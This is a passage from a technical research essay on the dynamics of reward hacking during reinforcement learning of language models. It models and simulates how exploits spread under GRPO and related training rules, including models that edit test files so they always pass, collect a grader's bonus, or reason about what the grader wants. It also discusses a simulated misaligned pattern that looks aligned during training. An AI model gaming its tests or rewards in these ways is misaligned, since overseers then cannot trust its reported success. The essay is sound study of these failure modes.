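Several papers analyze the same shortfall in other ways. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that on extremely hard prompts the normalized advantage of a correct answer is far too low, even in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that if the trainer doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the advantage of a lone success shrinks by nearly a factor of 3 in groups of eight and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates that on a prompt with a 5% success rate,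 all eight outputs in a group succeed or all fail 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick find that on such a prompt, groups of eight deliver on average 54% of the large-group update, and that reaching 95% would take groups of 69.

Bay and Yearick tested their formulas by simulating 6,000 prompts for 150 steps, with one logit per prompt and groups of eight. The fraction of unanimous groups, in which all eight answers succeeded or all eight failed, matched the formula with R² = 0.999. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached a 99% success rate with GRPO, compared with 88% without its division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The simulation left out clipping and shared parameters.

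*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a diversity bonus that lets two different answers coexist, and computes numerically where the mix should settle for each group size. Normalization shifts that point by up to 0.19, and the shift does not rise or fall steadily with group size. Policies trained from Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, settled within 0.01 of the calculated values at groups of four and eight. This supports the finite-group arithmetic for where the mix settles, but not for how long it takes to get there.

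### Resampling unanimous groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every response passes or every response fails, and samples more until the batch is full of mixed groups. If only the exploit can pass, every group DAPO keeps contains at least one exploit. While the exploit is rare, most of these groups contain exactly one, so each update raises its log-odds by about 2η√(G − 1)/G, however rare it is. For groups of 16, the increase is 0.48η per update, and it grows to 0.97η near the midpoint of the curve. Because the log-odds grow at a nearly constant rate, the exploit's share follows a nearly logistic curve.

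By this calculation, the midpoint comes after 7.2/η updates from a 1% start and 11.9/η from 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the starting share adds 4.7/η updates, so the wait grows logarithmically as the starting share falls. While exploits are rare, though, each update requires more samples. At a share of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain an exploit, so filling the batch takes about 63 times as many outputs. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, over prompts of mixed difficulty, total sampling was 3.5 times the usual amount.

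The calculation assumes that the trainer keeps resampling the same kind of prompt. A trainer that moves on to easier prompts fills its batches with groups that contain no exploits. Resampling also has much less effect if honest attempts sometimes pass, because most groups then already contain both passing and failing attempts.

### How honest skill sets the early slope

The square-root law also fails when honest attempts succeed at a rate q above zero. While the exploit is rare, nearly all the variation in reward comes from honest attempts, so σ is close to √(q(1 − q)), whatever the exploit's share. The reward gap is 1 − q. Divided by σ, it becomes

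gap in standard deviations = √((1 − q)/q)

The value √((1 − q)/q) is 3 at q = 0.1, 1 at q = 0.5 and 0.33 at q = 0.9. The log-odds initially rise at 2ηx times this value, so the wait is about √(q/(1 − q)) / (2ηx₀), which is proportional to 1/x₀ even in infinitely large groups. Square-root scaling can replace the 1/x₀ scaling only once the exploit's passes make up most of the successes. That requires the exploit's share to exceed q/(1 + q), which is about 9% at q = 0.1 and a third at q = 0.5.

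In the table, the exploit always passes and starts at 1%, and the midpoints are in units of 1/η.

| Honest success rate | Reward gap | Gap in standard deviations | Same, groups of 16 | Midpoint, GRPO with very large groups | Midpoint without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21 | 60 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 54 | 108 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 106 | 270 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 158 | 541 |

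At a given starting share, an exploit therefore spreads much faster on problems the model can't yet solve. If the model's solve rate rises from 10% to 90% during training, the early push toward an exploit falls ninefold.

Normalization weakens the protection that near-perfect skill gives against the exploit. At an honest success rate of 99%, the reward gap is only 0.01, but dividing it by the standard deviation raises it to 0.1 in very large groups. In groups of 16, the normalized gap is 0.037, which is still nearly four times the raw gap. It is smaller because in most of these groups all the honest attempts pass and the exploit gets no advantage.

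GRPO's published objective, as written out in *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also averages over the tokens of each output, which divides the output's contribution to the gradient by its length. In the two-logit model, the exploit's early speed then depends on its own length, and its late speed depends on the length of honest answers. Given the same rewards, an exploit that prints the expected values in 50 tokens would start spreading ten times faster than one that needs 500. Some recipes sum over tokens instead, which removes this difference.

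### Clipping and repeated passes

Trainers often make several parameter updates from one batch of outputs. After the first update, the policy in training no longer matches the one that produced the outputs. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips this ratio. The batch therefore stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the ratio passes an upper limit, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below a lower limit.

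*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical recipe for Qwen2.5-7B. It clips the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.28 and uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It splits each batch of 512 into 16 smaller batches and makes one update on each. One step on a training chart can therefore contain 16 updates, so step counts from different recipes are not comparable.

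Rad and colleagues show that clipping doesn't affect the expected curve when steps are small, because the probability ratio never reaches its limits. But a rare exploit can reach the upper limit quickly. At a learning rate of 0.5, one passing exploit among 15 failures raises the two-logit model's log-odds by 0.24, while an upper limit of 1.2 corresponds to a rise of 0.18. Small absolute changes in probability can also reach the limit. Deng, Chen and their co-authors found that late in training over 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 per update, but a token that goes from 1% to 2% is within that range and has a ratio of 2.

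Clipping roughly limits how fast an exploit can spread. If the exploit depends on one unlikely token, an upper clip limit of 1.2 lets its share grow by about 20% per batch, so rising from 1% to one half takes at least 22 batches. With a limit of 1.28, it takes at least 16. An exploit that needs four unlikely tokens can roughly double its share per batch at the 1.2 limit, because the limit applies to each token separately. These figures assume that clipping stops each token's increase exactly at the limit, but in a real model momentum or other prompts can carry a token past it.

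If every batch contains enough exploits to reach the clipping limit, the share grows by a constant percentage while it is small, as under the replicator equation. Repeated passes over a batch help reach that limit. With few passes and small steps, M passes act much like a learning rate M times larger. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, note that repeated updates shift the policy much more and that clipping bounds the shift. They also found that BF16, a common 16-bit number format, biases the computed ratio upward. Tokens then hit the upper limit too early, which holds back low-probability choices, including the first steps of a rare exploit.

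### Which KL penalty restores the replicator equation

How a KL penalty changes the curve depends on which policy the trainer measures the divergence from. If the trainer measures it from the current policy and solves each step exactly, the update is multiplicative weights, which gives the replicator equation. Rad and colleagues call this form "GRPO with KL regularization" in their summary. GRPO's usual objective penalizes divergence from a fixed reference model, such as the model before training, and this doesn't restore the replicator equation.

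The reference penalty pulls the log-odds L back toward L_ref, their value in the reference model. Rad and colleagues add −β(L − L_ref) to the rate of change of the log-odds, where β is the penalty's strength. They state that for any positive β the share has exactly one resting point, but their argument proves only that at least one exists. The push from the rewards grows and then shrinks as the share rises, so it can balance the penalty's pull at more than one share.

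An exploit that alone can pass gives a counterexample. With two logits and very large groups, the resting points solve

η / cosh(L/2) = β · (L − L_ref)

If the exploit starts at its reference share of 0.1% and β is a tenth of η, its share has equilibria at about 0.3%, 3.1% and 79%, and the middle one is unstable. The exploit therefore rises only to 0.3%, but it would continue to 79% if a few lucky samples lifted it above 3.1%. A reference penalty can thus block a rare behavior that it would not remove once it was common.

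Rad and colleagues' pull has the same strength at every share. An optimizer that takes an ordinary gradient step on the penalty multiplies both the pull and the reward push by x(1 − x), which changes the balance point. In the coding model, with a reference share of 1% and very large groups, a β above about 0.145 keeps the exploit's share below one half. With a smaller β, the exploit takes over completely, because the normalized gap keeps growing as honest failures become rare.

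Mroueh's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes GRPO with a reference penalty as one formula applied repeatedly to the success rate. With suitable penalty strengths, the rate settles above its starting value. Many runs, including Rad and colleagues' experiments and the Qwen2.5-7B recipe above, set the penalty to zero, so it doesn't affect their curves.

### Adam

Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient became a hundred times smaller, the steps would soon return to their former size.

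This could cancel the factor that makes rare behaviors wait. Everything that follows about Adam's effect on the curve is a derivation, not a measurement. Take the two-logit model, with an exploit that alone can pass, and a batch of N outputs. While the exploit is rare, its expected gradient is proportional to x, and the average squared gradient to x² + x/N. Adam then raises the log-odds at roughly

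2 · learning rate · √(N·x / (1 + N·x))

When batches contain many exploits (N·x is large), the exploit's log-odds rise at a constant speed, so its share follows a logistic curve. When most batches contain none, the speed is proportional to √x, and the wait for the exploit to become common grows as 1/√x₀, where x₀ is its starting share. With 256 outputs per batch, the log-odds rise at 85% of their top speed when the exploit's share is 1%, 45% when it is 0.1%, and 1.6% when it is one in a million. Under the ordinary policy gradient, they rise at 4% of their top speed when the share is 1%.

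This argument is weaker for a real network, whose parameters are shared across many behaviors and prompts. If the gradients from everything else dominate Adam's running average of squared gradients, that average hardly depends on the exploit's share. Adam then rescales the exploit's gradient by a nearly constant factor and leaves the factor x in place. Adam's effect on a given exploit could therefore range from fully restoring constant speed to leaving the curve's shape unchanged.

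*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) models training on outdated samples and includes an optimizer whose response levels off as its input grows. The paper presents this optimizer as an illustration and does not derive its response from measurements of GRPO, so the model provides no evidence about Adam.

Prime Intellect's hidden-bonus runs allow an indirect check on the square-root law. If the law holds, dividing each word's time to one half by (1 − 2x₀)/√(x₀(1 − x₀)) should give the same number for every word. It gives between 2.3 and 3.5 steps for the four words that reached one half, and at least 4.0 for "Tuesday", the rarest. Dividing by the logistic formula instead gives values from 4.3 to more than 15, and the ordinary policy-gradient formula gives values from 1.3 down to about 0.3. The square root fits best, but five words with uncertain starting shares are weak evidence.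 GRPO's division and Adam's rescaling can both produce a square root, so the fit wouldn't identify the cause.

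## Simulations with several behaviors, improving skills and many prompts

The coding model has two behaviors with fixed rewards on one kind of task. A real model also produces useless output, gets better with practice, and trains on thousands of different prompts at once. Each of these changes the shape of the curve, and the evidence for how comes mostly from simulations and from small cases where the equations can be solved exactly.

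### The replicator equation with more than two behaviors

With fixed rewards, the replicator equation has an exact solution for any number of behaviors. Each starting share grows exponentially at a rate set by its own reward, and a common denominator brings the total back to 100%:

xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(0) · exp(η rᵢ t) / (sum of xⱼ(0) · exp(η rⱼ t) over all behaviors)

The log-odds of the best behavior against everything else then rise at

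η · (its reward − the average reward of its rivals)

where the average weights each rival by its current share. If all the rivals earn the same, this speed is constant and the curve is logistic. If they don't, the better rivals displace the worse ones and the rivals' average climbs, so the log-odds of the best behavior rise more and more slowly.

Suppose the coding model starts training with little skill. At first, 70% of its outputs are broken programs, which earn a reward of 0. Another 25% are competent honest attempts, which earn 0.8 on average, and 5% are exploits, which earn 1.0. The learning rate is 0.5, as before. The exploit's log-odds rise by 0.39 per step at the start, when most of the other outputs are broken programs, and by only 0.1 per step once the broken programs are gone. Fitting a straight line to the later log-odds and extending it back to step 0 would give a starting share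 of 17%, more than three times the true 5%.

The share of honest attempts rises until the average reward passes 0.8, then falls. It peaks at 64% around step 8, and the exploit's share passes one half at step 16. Between those steps, honest attempts are the most common output, but the exploit gains on them at every step because the ratio of two behaviors' shares always shifts in favor of the one with the higher reward.

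### A better behavior that loses ground

Under the softmax policy gradient that last statement fails. The average reward at the start is 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.25. Each logit moves in proportion to the behavior's share times its advantage:

exploit: 0.05 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0375

honest: 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.25) = 0.1375

broken: 0.70 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.175

The honest logit gets an update almost four times as large as the exploit logit's, although the exploit earns more, so the ratio of exploits to honest attempts falls. The table gives the shares for both rules, calculated from the equations.

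| Step | Replicator: exploit | honest | broken | Softmax gradient: exploit | honest | broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 70% | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| 10 | 34% | 63% | 3% | 6.8% | 63% | 30% |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 5.9% | 82% | 12% |
| 75 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 4.4% | 93% | 2% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 91% | 1% |
| 300 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 39% | 1% |

Under the softmax gradient, the exploit's share briefly rises to 6.9% as broken programs disappear, then falls below its starting value. Honest attempts peak at about 94% near step 110. If training stopped there, the model would have learned the task and would cheat less than it did before training. With further training, the exploit's share reaches one half around step 292.

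A few remaining broken programs slow the exploit considerably, through the self-trapping that Mei and Osband describe. An exploit that starts at 5% would need about 124 steps against honest attempts alone.

In general, the better of two behaviors loses ground to the worse one as long as

x₁/x₂ < (r₂ − r̄) / (r₁ − r̄)

where behavior 1 has the higher reward. The right side is 0.73 at the start of the example and shrinks toward zero as the average reward approaches 0.8, so the reversal is always temporary. If broken programs still make up 70% of outputs, the exploit gains on the honest attempts from the first step only if it starts above roughly 12.6%.

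Barzdukas and colleagues found coordinates that make the whole contest easier to follow. They replace each logit z with v = exp(−z), which is large for a rare behavior. The differences between the v's then depend only on the rewards and a single clock C(t) that all behaviors share:

v₁(t) − v₂(t) = v₁(0) − v₂(0) − (r₁ − r₂) · C(t)

If the arbitrary constant in the logits is chosen so that each v starts as the inverse of the behavior's share, v starts at 20 for the exploit and 4 for the honest behavior. This gap of 16 closes by 0.2 per tick, so the two shares are equal when the clock reaches 80. The clock's speed varies, because it is the learning rate divided by the sum of all the 1/v. The changes in the logits add up to zero at every step, so the product of the v's stays constant, and this determines how many steps the clock takes to reach a given reading. In the example, it takes about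 291 steps to reach 80.

Barzdukas and colleagues proved that when two behaviors tie for the highest reward, the more common one pulls further ahead, but they left open whether the rarer one disappears. The fixed product implies that it does. The v's of all worse behaviors grow without limit, so the product of the tied v's must shrink to zero. Tied v's keep a constant difference, so only the smallest can shrink to zero. It belongs to the most common of the tied behaviors, and its probability goes to one. This takes a very long time. With one worse behavior, the probability of the rarer of the tied pair falls only as one over the square root of the number of steps.

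*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets up a similar three-action softmax policy, trained with the average GRPO update and two separate rewards, for example one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. An empty action earns neither. A terse action always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability c. A careful action is correct more often, with probability c + (1 − c)ρ, but earns the brevity reward only with probability c. If the trainer adds the two rewards, the terse action earns (1 − c)(1 − ρ) more on average. With c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, the terse action averages 1.5 and the careful one 1.3, so the careful action corresponds to the honest programmer. If the careful action starts out more common, it can lead for a long time even though the terse action earns more.

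### Geodesic's simulations

In July 2026, Geodesic simulated this kind of three-way contest with both exact gradients and sampled outputs. The sampled runs used a leave-one-out update, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs in its group. It amounts to GRPO with a single update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. Geodesic expects GRPO itself to behave similarly.

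In the simplest case, two actions earn the same reward and a third earns less. Twenty sampled runs began with the two better actions equally likely, and the exact gradient would have kept them equal. The runs drifted apart because whichever action a run happened to draw more often in the first steps became more likely, and so was drawn more often again. The runs scattered widely with small groups and a high learning rate, while most stayed closer to the even split with large groups and a low learning rate.

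The other contest is between faithful work and a hack that always succeeds. A hack that starts out rare takes over only after the policy has learned faithful work. With exact gradients, a policy that starts with equal chances of the two moves toward the hack from the beginning. The reversal condition explains both outcomes. Early in training, the average reward is low and the two advantages are nearly equal, so the starting shares determine which logit rises faster. Once most outputs succeed, faithful work has almost no advantage left, and the hack's advantage of about 0.2 is the only large one.

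Geodesic ran the same contest with sampled outputs from four starting points. From some of them, the final policies ranged all the way from faithful work to the hack. Some runs learn the hack even from starts that look safe under exact gradients, because a small group can by chance contain more exploits than honest attempts. In the example with 5% exploits and 25% honest attempts, this happens in about 6% of groups of eight and well under 1% of groups of 64. A few such groups near the start of a run are enough to change which behavior gets the larger push.

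Another simulation, by Geodesic, included two behaviors that the reward can't separate. The policy had three "cognitive patterns": one that usually fails, an aligned one that usually succeeds, and a misaligned one that succeeds equally often in training but behaves differently elsewhere. Runs with different starting mixtures of the aligned and misaligned patterns had indistinguishable success curves during training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern generalized well. A smooth sigmoid in the success rate can therefore hide a change in the balance between these two patterns, because the curve shows only their combined share.

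Geodesic's simulations cover a single task and three actions, and the exact paths depend on the softmax form with one logit per action. The post states that the toy models do not prove that the same effects occur in language models, and it lists more actions, other parameterizations and many tasks as open extensions.

### Skills that improve with use

So far every behavior has kept its reward. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, lets the rewards change with practice. It asks when training would produce a model that habitually reasons about its reward, for instance about what the grader wants, and acts on that reasoning. Such reasoning isn't needed for a high score, since a model could in the extreme case memorize a good action for every task. *Physics of RL* therefore splits the outputs on each task environment into those that contain reward-seeking reasoning, with share p, and those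 that don't:

expected reward = p · (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) · (local skill)

A skill is the average reward of one kind of output. The difference between the two skills is the reward gap, and p takes the place of the exploit's share. If the skills never changed, this would be the ordinary competition between two behaviors. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, at a speed set by a constant called its learnability. Both skills have the same maximum. When reward-seeking makes up 1% of outputs, the local skill gets 99 times as much practice as the reward-seeking skill.

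The outcome depends on whether p, the share of reward-seeking, grows large before the local skill catches up with the reward-seeking skill. Suppose the reward-seeking skill is 0.9 and the local skill starts at 0.5. Practice adds 0.01 per step to the log-odds of the local skill, so it catches up after about 220 steps. The gap in skill, summed over those steps, is about 37. Under the replicator equation with a learning rate of 0.05 for p, this raises the share of reward-seeking from 1% to about 6%. The local skill is then the better one, and the share falls again. If practice works four times more slowly, the accumulated gap becomes large enough for the share to pass one half. *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can also win with no initial advantage in skill, if it improves fast enough with use to overtake the local skill while the local skill is still improving.

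### More environments and the claimed scaling law

*Physics of RL* then trains on many environments at once and lets improvement on one carry over to others, with separate amounts of transfer for reward-seeking reasoning and each of the two skills. If all environments are alike, the equations reduce to those of a single environment whose learnabilities grow with the number of environments. The outcome depends on which quantities transfer best. If reasoning about the grader carries over between environments and local tricks don't, each added environment speeds up the growth of reward-seeking but not of the local skill.

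The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. Its main claim is that critical diversity rises as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls, roughly following a power law (a straight line on a log-log chart).

We can use a simplified version of the model to work out which learning rule would give a power law. Suppose that on each environment, the local skill closes the gap once the learning rate times the accumulated gap reaches 0.5. Reward-seeking transfers perfectly between environments and local skill not at all, so N environments together supply a push of 0.5 · N. The midpoint formulas give the push needed to reach one half.

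| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed, replicator equation | Environments needed, softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 109 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 1,013 |
| 0.01% | 19 | about 10,000 |

Under the policy gradient, a behavior that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments to take over, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Under the replicator equation, it needs only four or five more environments, and the line flattens out. The claimed scaling therefore seems to come from the same factor of x that delays a rare exploit. A recipe that weakens this factor, as large-group GRPO and possibly Adam do, should also weaken the scaling, so that a rare kind of reasoning could take over with far fewer environments.

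*Physics of RL* also simulated different environments as points in an abstract space, where transfer between two environments weakens with distance. It tried three spaces: four dimensions with ordinary tails, four dimensions with heavy tails, and 100 dimensions. The simulations used up to 10,000 environments, with random learnabilities and starting skills. The slope of the line was similar in all three spaces. The heights of the lines are not informative, because the simulations rescaled each space so that its critical diversity matched a chosen value at one starting probability.

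*Physics of RL* assumes that every output either is or isn't reward-seeking, that one number describes this tendency, that transfers add up, and that practice at one skill never helps the other. The post calls the last assumption probably unrealistic, and says reward-seeking would win more easily if reward-seeking outputs benefited from local skill. Training on successively harder environments seemed to lead to the same qualitative conclusions. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort of reasoning about the grader. If that reasoning depends on local skill in every environment anyway, training might do better to improve the local skill directly. The post considers further analysis of the equations hardly worthwhile until experiments confirm some of their features. It proposes using small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer, because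 it considers checking the assumptions one by one in existing training runs "hopelessly difficult".

### Averaging over prompts

Training charts usually show the exploit rate averaged over all prompts. This average may not be a clean sigmoid even when the curve for each prompt is.

In one example, two equal-sized groups of prompts follow the replicator equation with a selection rate of 0.1 per step. The exploit reaches 50% of outputs at step 50 in one group and at step 150 in the other. Its share goes from 10% to 90% in 44 steps within each group, but the average across both groups takes 128 steps. The average stays between 48% and 52% from step 80 to step 120 before rising again. An engineer who saw only the average might mistake this plateau for a stable mixture of honest and exploiting outputs.

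If the midpoints are instead spread evenly between steps 50 and 150, the prompts' rises overlap and the average climbs in nearly a straight line from 20% to 80%. It gains about one percentage point per step, while each single prompt gains up to 2.5. The average's rise time of 89 steps implies a selection rate of 0.05, half the true value. In both cases the average curve is flatter than the curve for any single prompt, so a logistic fit to the average would underestimate the reward gap or the learning rate.

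Midpoints can differ between prompts because exploits may start out more common on some of them, and because the reward gap is larger where honest attempts fail more often. On some prompts, the exploit may not work at all. If it works on only 60% of prompts, the average exploit rate levels off at 60%, even though each prompt ends up with either all exploits or none.

The distortion comes from averaging shares. Under the replicator equation with constant gaps, the log-odds for each prompt rise in a straight line, and so does their average. Estimating the exploit share for each prompt, converting it to log-odds and then averaging would therefore recover the mean selection rate, though this takes many samples per prompt while exploits are rare. Averaging shares over repeated runs can also distort the curve. If chance makes some runs take off early and others late, as in Geodesic's simulations,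 the mean curve is flatter than that of a typical run.

### Transfer between prompts

In a language model the prompts share parameters, so an update on one prompt changes the exploit's log-odds on others. Suppose honest attempts pass 50% of the time on one prompt and 90% on another, and exploits start at 1% on both. With a learning rate of 0.5, the selection rates are 0.25 and 0.05 per step, and the replicator midpoints are 18 and 92 steps. If each prompt's update also shifts the other's log-odds by half as much, the rates become 0.275 and 0.175, and the midpoints move to 17 and 26 steps. With complete transfer, both prompts follow the same curve, with a midpoint at 15 steps. Transfer brings the midpoints closer together, so the averaged curve gets steeper and looks more like a single sigmoid.

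Transfer can also spread an exploit to prompts where it gets no extra reward. Suppose the exploit is spreading on one prompt, and a tenth of each change in its log-odds transfers to a second prompt, where honest attempts always pass and the reward gap is therefore zero. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds on the first prompt keep rising even after the exploit has taken over, so the exploit also takes over the second prompt, at a tenth of the speed. Under the softmax policy gradient, the changes shrink as the exploit takes over the first prompt. Going from 1% to 99% there raises its log-odds by 9.2, and a tenth of that raises its share on the second prompt only from 1% to 2.5%. If half of each change transferred, the same takeover would bring the second prompt to 50%.

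These figures assume a fixed amount of transfer between prompts. In a network, transfer depends on how similar the prompts are, and it probably changes during training as the exploit turns from a trick for one kind of test into a general habit. The exploit would spread on one prompt after another if there were little transfer between them, and on all of them at about the same time if there were a lot. How closely a measured exploit rate follows a single sigmoid therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the learning rule.

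## Controlled experiments: do exploit shares follow these curves?

The replicator equation, the softmax policy gradient and GRPO make different predictions about how long an exploit stays rare and how its share levels off, so an experiment could tell them apart by recording that share from the first training steps. Researchers have mostly recorded other measures, such as accuracy, the step at which the share passes one half, or the exploit rate among high-scoring outputs. Their results still test what the formulas predict about how an exploit's spread depends on the reward gap, the starting share and the training recipe.

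### How to test a curve

Each law gives a straight line when the right function of the exploit's share x is plotted against the step count. That function is the log-odds L for the replicator equation, L + sinh L for the softmax policy gradient, and φ = (2x − 1)/√(x(1 − x)) for GRPO with very large groups when only the exploit can pass. If the reward gap changes during the run, the horizontal axis has to be the accumulated gap instead of the step count.

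Data from the middle of a takeover can't distinguish the softmax curve from the logistic curve. A logistic curve drawn through the 20% and 80% points of a softmax curve differs from it by at most 1.8 percentage points between them, while a batch of 256 outputs measures a share of two thirds with a standard error of 2.9 points. The final approach to 100% could in principle distinguish them, because the softmax curve levels off much more slowly. But the measured share also stays below 100% if the exploit doesn't work on some prompts or the detector misses some exploits, and both effects look like a slow tail.

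The early part of the curve is more useful. When the true softmax share is 5%, the logistic curve fitted through the middle gives 0.5%, which is the difference between 13 exploits and one in 256 outputs. Comparing how long successive doublings take is a test that needs no fitting. While the exploit is rare, each doubling of its share takes as long as the one before under the replicator equation, half as long under the softmax policy gradient, and about 70% as long under the square-root law of large-group GRPO. Going from 1% to 8% gives three doublings to compare. Measuring a share of 1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 2,500 outputs, far more than most training batches contain, so the experimenter has to save the model at intervals and sample from the saved copies.

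The ratio of the midpoint to the rise time is also informative because the learning rate and the reward gap scale both times by the same factor, which cancels. The table gives this ratio for each law, calculated from the formulas.

| Starting share | Replicator equation | GRPO, very large groups, only the exploit passes | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 5.9 | 38 |
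| 0.01% | 2.1 | 19 | 377 |

All of these tests need labels from outside the grader. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the full record of a training run, including every prompt, output, reward and parameter, looks statistically the same whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are exploits. A rising reward curve therefore can't replace a measurement of the exploit share.

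### Changing the reward gap

Rad and colleagues varied the reward gap by flipping the grader's verdicts at random with fixed probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with eight outputs per prompt and no KL penalty. They ran each setting with five random seeds and measured accuracy on 594 held-out problems, of which the untrained model solved about 12.8%.

Their GRPO equation predicts the ratio of each noisy run's initial speed to the noise-free run's. The last column of the table shows this ratio times the noise-free gain of 8.0 points. This estimate is rough because it treats every problem as equally hard and ignores changes in speed during the run.

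| Youden's index | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Measured change in accuracy (points) | Change expected from the initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +8.0 | +8.0 (reference) |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | +5.8 | +4.1 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | +3.2 | +4.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | −12.6 | −0.5 |

When the grader favors correct answers, the equation predicts the gain to within two points. For the one setting that favors wrong answers, it predicts a barely noticeable decline, but accuracy fell to 0.16%. In log-odds, the model moved almost eight times as far as in the noise-free run, on a signal a tenth as strong. The decline should also have slowed as correct answers became rare. Rad and colleagues suggest that declining models write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, so that the effective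 index falls below −0.1. Alternatively, the model may have learned a single way of failing that works on every prompt, so that each update on one prompt reinforced it on all the others. For a grader that favors the wrong behavior, which is the case that resembles a takeover by an exploit, the experiment confirms the predicted direction but not the predicted speed.

The resemblance is also limited. Wrong answers already made up 87% of outputs at the start, so the run could not show a long delay before they spread. Random errors reward all wrong answers alike, so there is no particular trick for the model to discover. Rad and colleagues did not fit a curve to their accuracy data.

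A fixed bonus for one habit is closer to a real exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two open-ended tasks, instruction following and health questions. A larger judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, self-praise, or a rigid structure. Because they logged the two scores separately, they could see how much of the reward came from the bonus.

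The model learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. Wang and colleagues define onset as the step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers pass set thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature appears more often in good answers than in bad ones.

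| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instruction following | Rigid structure | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
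| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Features that were more common in good answers began to spread earlier. All the laws predict this, because the reward gap for a feature is the bonus plus the difference in clean score between answers with and without it. Answers with self-praise had lower clean scores at the start, which offset part of the bonus. The features probably also differed in how often the untrained model produced them, which would shift the onsets too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The main experiment had one run per combination, so chance may explain small differences such as the one between steps 68 and 91.

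The finding that fits the laws least well is that a larger bonus did not speed up the spread of the rigid structure. Wang and colleagues repeated representative runs with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and the structure took about 140 steps each time to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. Under an unnormalized policy gradient, the rise should have taken about a third as long with the largest bonus as with the smallest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to produce the feature determines the speed. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the rigid structure in 66% of 300 trials and the other features in 95% to 100%. But if difficulty were the only cause, the spread would be slower at every bonus size, and a larger bonus would still speed it up.

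Two features of the setup could produce that independence. One is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the bonus causes most of the variation in reward, a larger bonus increases the divisor in proportion, so the size of the bonus cancels out.

The other candidate explanation is how they measured frequency. They counted the feature only among answers with a total score of at least 0.99. With a bonus of 0.5, an answer with the feature needs a clean score of 0.49 to qualify, while one without it needs 0.99. If the feature makes an answer k times as likely to qualify, the odds of the feature among high-scoring answers are k times the true odds. If k is 5, a true share of 5% is measured as 21%. A larger bonus raises k, so the same measured 20% corresponds to a lower true share, at which the softmax policy gradient changes the share more slowly. That would offset some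 of the speedup from the larger bonus.

The selection also affects any test of the curve's shape. As long as k stays constant, the selection adds ln k to the log-odds. The straight line predicted by the replicator equation stays straight, but the test of L + sinh L fails even for a perfect softmax curve. Wang and colleagues fitted neither curve. They report that the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset in every run except the one with the rigid structure. Any of the laws could produce that rise with a suitable learning rate.

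### Changing the starting share

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) controlled how common an exploit was before reinforcement learning began. The model must combine a given set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test that checks it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or making the test always pass. Training rewards passing the test and gives a basic reward for correct formatting. A separate check of the arithmetic, which does not affect the reward, shows which passes are exploits.

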